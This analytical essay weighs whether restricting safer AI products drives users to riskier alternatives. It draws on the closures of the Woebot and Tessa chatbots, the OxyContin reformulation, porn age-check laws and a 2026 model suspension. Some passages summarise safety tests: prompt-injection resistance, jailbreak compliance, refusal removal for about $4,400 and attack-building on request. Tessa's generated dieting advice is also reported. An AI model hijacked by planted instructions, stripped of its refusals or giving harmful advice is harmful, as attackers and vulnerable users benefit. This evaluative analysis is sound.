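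Darcy blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, as Aguilar (2025) reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*. These were a problem even before the company tried adding generative AI, which writes new replies instead of choosing prepared ones. The FDA had also not explained how developers should test products based on language models. Nine people stayed at the company to work on something that would avoid FDA review. Competition may also have contributed. *Woebot (2017–2025)*, an anonymous blog post, quotes the news site STAT as reporting that newer conversational AI hastened the shutdown.

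The company withdrew Woebot from everyone, including people who were happy with it, so this isn't a clear case of users abandoning a weak product. The cost of approval contributed to the decision to withdraw this cautious product, while general chatbots that nobody had approved as therapists stayed available.

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, shows why a company might limit a chatbot to scripted replies. Psychologists built it with a small set of prewritten replies for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit. One of them, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, said that by design it "couldn't go off the rails". In 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that generated new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years,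 tried Tessa in May 2023. It suggested she lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. Cass says NEDA's contract covered the new feature, while NEDA says nobody told it about the change.

Scripts can also contain bad advice. In October 2022, Tessa told another tester to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. The head of Cass says this reply was prewritten, though Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. If he is right, the harmful advice was in the script, where the organisation could find and delete it.

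NEDA was closing its human helpline at the same time, so the tens of thousands of people who had used it each year lost both the helpline and the chatbot that NEDA had promoted. NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, but neither can answer a person's questions.

### Did Woebot's users go to general chatbots?

Many people already used general chatbots for this kind of conversation. Therapy and companionship ranked first in Harvard Business Review's 2025 list of uses for generative AI, according to the law firm Steptoe, which also cites OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. The ranking doesn't count users, so the exact total is uncertain, but it must be well into the millions because conversations about suicide are only part of mental health use. In *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025),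 one app founder says that people who use AI this way will not go back.

Nobody seems to have published evidence of where Woebot's users went. About 1.5 million people had used the app, and even if all of them had moved to ChatGPT, they would have been hard to notice among its hundreds of millions of users. Some had probably stopped using Woebot long before it closed, and others may already have been using ChatGPT too.

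Users could not have switched to an approved replacement. Steptoe notes that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorised is for mental health. In November 2025, the agency's advisers discussed what evidence it should require for a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression, according to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). Some developers also withdraw by choice. The founder of Yara, an AI therapy app, told Fortune (2025) that making such models safe was too big a problem for a small startup. He had run out of money by then, but was reluctant to ask an interested investor for more while he had these worries.

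A product could combine a script's safety with a language model's fluency. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a diabetes app, UpDoc, in which a language model talks to the patient while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose, following a plan from the patient's doctor. Therapy is harder to divide this way because the conversation is most of the treatment.

### The OxyContin precedent

Economists have measured this kind of substitution much more carefully for a painkiller. OxyContin was the most widely abused prescription opioid in the United States, and people crushed the pills to snort or inject them. In 2010, its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to break, crush or dissolve. It turned to jelly when crushed, according to The Daily Beast's *'Safer' OxyContin Caused Thousands of Heroin Deaths, Researchers Find* (2017). Like a safety classifier, the new pill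 targeted misuse but still worked for patients who swallowed it whole.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for the month when trends in opioid use and heroin deaths changed. They found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb a month later. Heroin deaths also grew more in areas where heroin and opioids had been easier to get before the reformulation. The combined number of deaths from heroin and opioids did not fall, because each opioid death that the reformulation prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

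Alpert, Powell and Pacula, economists at RAND and the Wharton School, compared states instead. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, and they did. The economists attributed as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new pill. Their comparison improves on a simple before-and-after study because a nationwide change, such as cheaper heroin, can't by itself explain why deaths rose more in states with more earlier misuse.

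Other changes could still have contributed, such as the crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions with little medical supervision. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* describes how people who depended on these clinics could no longer get or afford the pills. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, a study of people who switched, calls the research on laws and reformulations limited and its findings mixed. Some studies find that the move to heroin began before 2010. Only a small share of patients with opioid prescriptions appears to switch.

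A small share of users switching can still cancel out the benefit if the alternative is dangerous enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old pill kills 10 of every 1,000 people who misuse it, the new pill kills 5, and heroin kills 30. If 20% of misusers switch to heroin, then among 1,000 misusers, 4 of the 800 who stay on the pill die and 6 of the 200 who switch die, for the same total of 10 deaths.

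The opioid result probably exaggerates what ordinary AI users would do. Many people who switched were addicted, and stopping would have made them ill. Someone whose chatbot refuses a question about a virus can usually drop the subject or search for the answer. Heroin was also far more dangerous than a prescription pill, whereas another company's chatbot may be about as safe as the one the user left.

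The OxyContin reformulation may be a better guide to deliberate misuse. An attacker wants the very ability the developer removed, and so has a strong reason to look for it elsewhere. Evans and colleagues conclude in a Cato Institute research brief that readily available substitutes easily undo the benefits of reformulation. The same applies to AI, but only if the substitute model can do the dangerous task. If every other model is much weaker, an attacker who switches may still be worse off.

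### Age checks on pornography sites

Switching websites is a much closer comparison to switching chatbots than switching drugs is, because it takes almost no effort. Since 2023, many US states have required pornography sites to verify visitors' ages instead of accepting their word. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 25 states had such laws in force by January 2026, and the Supreme Court had upheld one of them.

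In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in states with age-verification laws to those in a mix of states without them, weighted to match earlier search trends. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, had fallen by 51%. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, by 23.6%.

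The first two percentages don't mean that nearly everyone moved, because the two sites started with different numbers of searches. If people had made 100 searches for the first site and 50 for the second before the law, the first would have lost 51 and the second gained 24. More than half of the lost searches would have gone elsewhere or stopped. Search counts also don't measure visits or show the searcher's age. The laws could have worked on some teenagers while adults looked for a way around them.

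The alternatives were easy to reach. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites through two commercial VPNs. Only one site appeared to detect and block the VPNs, and two others checked ages wherever the visitor seemed to be. Visitors could open the rest by choosing a VPN server in a country without an age-check law. Americans also had a legal alternative that needed no VPN. The state laws apply only to sites where more than about a third of the content is sexual, which excludes Reddit, as *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) points out. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that banning VPNs would also affect employees who use them to reach their company's network.

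These results are weaker evidence of how users respond when a product only gets worse. Pornhub was unavailable in 23 states by February 2026, so many of its visitors had lost the site altogether. Others were avoiding an identity check rather than looking for better videos. The closest parallel in AI is therefore trusted access. Some honest programmers may switch to a rival product rather than hand over identity documents, even if they would easily pass the check. But a smaller share of users should switch, because a programmer who leaves the strongest model usually gives up some capability, while one adult site can replace another almost perfectly.

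### Developer traffic while Fable 5 was offline

The US government's export order of 12 June 2026 was close to a natural experiment, because it made Fable 5 unavailable for nearly three weeks for reasons unrelated to what its users wanted. Some of those users reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch between models, so it is a good place to see whether people move quickly when they lose a strong one.

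*Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post using OpenRouter's daily data, argues that developers moved to GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. It measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The table gives the post's weekly figures. Where the post doesn't state Anthropic's tokens, they were calculated from Anthropic's share.

| Week in June 2026 | Total tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens | GLM's reported share |
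|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion | 0% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 launched and suspended) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 5.95 trillion | 0% |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.63 trillion | 6.7% |

Developers were already using GLM in early June, when the post's daily table shows them sending the older GLM-5.1 about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total. The weekly shares seem to count only GLM-5.2, because its daily traffic adds up to almost exactly the reported 4.7% and 6.7%. With both versions included, GLM's share of traffic grew from between 1% and 2% to about 7%.

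The timing suggests that GLM's traffic rose more because of its new model than because of the suspension. In the three days after Fable 5 went offline, GLM's traffic was lower than before, at 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens. The first two days were a weekend, but the third was a Monday. Traffic then jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, the day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the day after. Tunguz, an investor who follows OpenRouter's figures, finds that use of open-weight models surges with each launch as developers try them out.

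Other companies also lost share to the newcomers, although no government had suspended their models. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 4.3 points between the second and fourth weeks, from 15.6% to 11.3%, while Anthropic fell 3.1 points. Compared with the week before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's share had fallen by only 1.5 points. So even if GLM had gained all of Anthropic's lost share, most of GLM's growth must have come from elsewhere. Losing Fable 5 may have led some developers to try GLM-5.2, but these figures can't distinguish them from those who would have tried it anyway.

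Most of Anthropic's traffic stayed. Its customers sent about a fifth more tokens in the last week of June than in the week before the launch, even though Fable 5 was unavailable. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected (quoted in Willison, 2026), and Vercel told developers the same in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, so the easiest replacement for Fable 5 was an older Claude model with Anthropic's safeguards. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, so few companies had built anything that depended on it. Users who had relied on a model for a year might have reacted more strongly or found it harder to leave.

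OpenRouter's own data can't confirm or refute the June shares. Its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) covers periods of at most thirty days, so the figures from mid-September don't go back to June. OpenRouter warns that the rankings cover only traffic through its service and that they count tokens, not users or requests. A developer who left OpenRouter for Anthropic's own service would therefore look like a customer Anthropic had lost, and a developer who moved a single wordy agent to GLM would look like many users. The rankings also leave out requests that users keep private.

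By 2 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension began, forum users were angrier with Anthropic than with the government, and some had started calling the returning model "Feeble". These complaints don't show how many people left. The weekly figures stop before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so they can't show how many people came back.

### Why American companies use Chinese models

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had investigated Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees attribute adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. Cost and customisation would still be reasons to use Chinese models even if American developers removed every safeguard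 from their own.

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. Someone who uses Cursor may have moved to a Chinese model without choosing to or noticing.

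The companies were also still using American AI. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang wrote in July that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 together with Fable 5 beat a pair of Anthropic models at a lower cost in the company's tests, according to Yang (2026) in the Chinese outlet DoNews. DoorDash sent its simpler tasks to Kimi. A count of who "uses Chinese models" doesn't show that the same company can be a customer of both the stricter product and the looser one.

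Switching back is often easy. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash told the committees it could need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The two Republican chairmen warn of dependence and compare these models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's answer suggests that the comparison fits some uses much better than others.

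None of this shows that weaker American models caused the move. But a small weakening can matter more when the stricter model costs much more than the alternative. If a company pays ten times as much for the stricter model because it is better, it has less reason to keep paying when a classifier sends some of its work to an older model. Nobody has measured how many customers would switch over such a small change.

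### How safe are the open-weight models?

Moving to an open-weight model increases harm only if that model is more dangerous for the person or for others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, which was then about six months old. The table gives some of the scores. For these tests, the American companies' safeguards outside the models were switched off so that CAISI could measure the models' full ability.

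| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Translating programs into another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

For an honest developer, GLM-5.2 seemed less capable but not especially unsafe. CAISI tried publicly known attacks that plant instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents, and none of them hijacked the model. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. A company that moved from Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2 would probably see more mistakes and be somewhat less protected from hijacking.

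The bigger difference is in how easily the models can be misused. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten test tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks step by step. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals altogether. According to the House committees, cutting a newer Z.ai model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% costs an estimated $4,400, which a serious attacker could easily afford.

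In June, an attacker who switched to GLM-5.2 because of the fallback still lost valuable capability. Mythos Preview, which is slightly less capable than Fable 5, scored well over twice as high as GLM-5.2 on browser attacks. That advantage soon shrank, as CAISI scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32% on the same test. In September, five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks at a comparable level, according to the House committees.

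The House committees also describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that attackers already use open-weight models, but it doesn't show whether this attacker had first tried a safer product and been refused.

Safety also varies between Chinese models and between years. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests when the testers used publicly known tricks, compared with 5% to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. One American model also cost 35% less on average that year than DeepSeek's models for similar performance. By May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than other models of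 similar ability. A developer that relied on a 2025 estimate of the alternative available to its users would have been wrong about both its price and its safety a year later.

### The break-even share for a therapy chatbot

Suppose a company must choose between a scripted therapy chatbot and a generative one it designed for therapy. In this invented example, the scripted chatbot harms 4 of every 1,000 users (W) and the generative one harms 6 (S). Some people will find the scripted chatbot too limited and leave. The break-even share, (S − W) / (O − W), depends on what those people do next.

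| What people do after leaving | Harm per 1,000 (O) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Use a general chatbot as safe as the company's generative one | 6 | 100% |
| Use a more harmful general chatbot | 9 | 40% |
| Get no help | 14 | 20% |

In the first row, the scripted chatbot can't increase total harm, because people who leave it are no worse off than they would have been with the generative one, and those who stay are safer. Moving to a general chatbot is therefore a problem only if that chatbot is more harmful than the stronger product the company could have offered. In these figures, people who give up on getting help offset more of the benefit than people who move to a less safe product.

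Closing the app, by contrast, forces every user to leave, so total harm changes from W to O. It rises if the average alternative is more harmful than the scripted chatbot. For Woebot, every quantity in this calculation is unknown. Nobody has compared injuries among its users with injuries among similar people who used a generative chatbot, a general-purpose one or nothing, and nobody knows how many users would have left if the app had stayed open or whether the most vulnerable would have left first.

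The company could have learned some of this by asking users what they planned to use next, then following up a few months later. But it had promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July 2025, a month after the closure. This protected people who had confided in the app but left little time to find out what happened to them.
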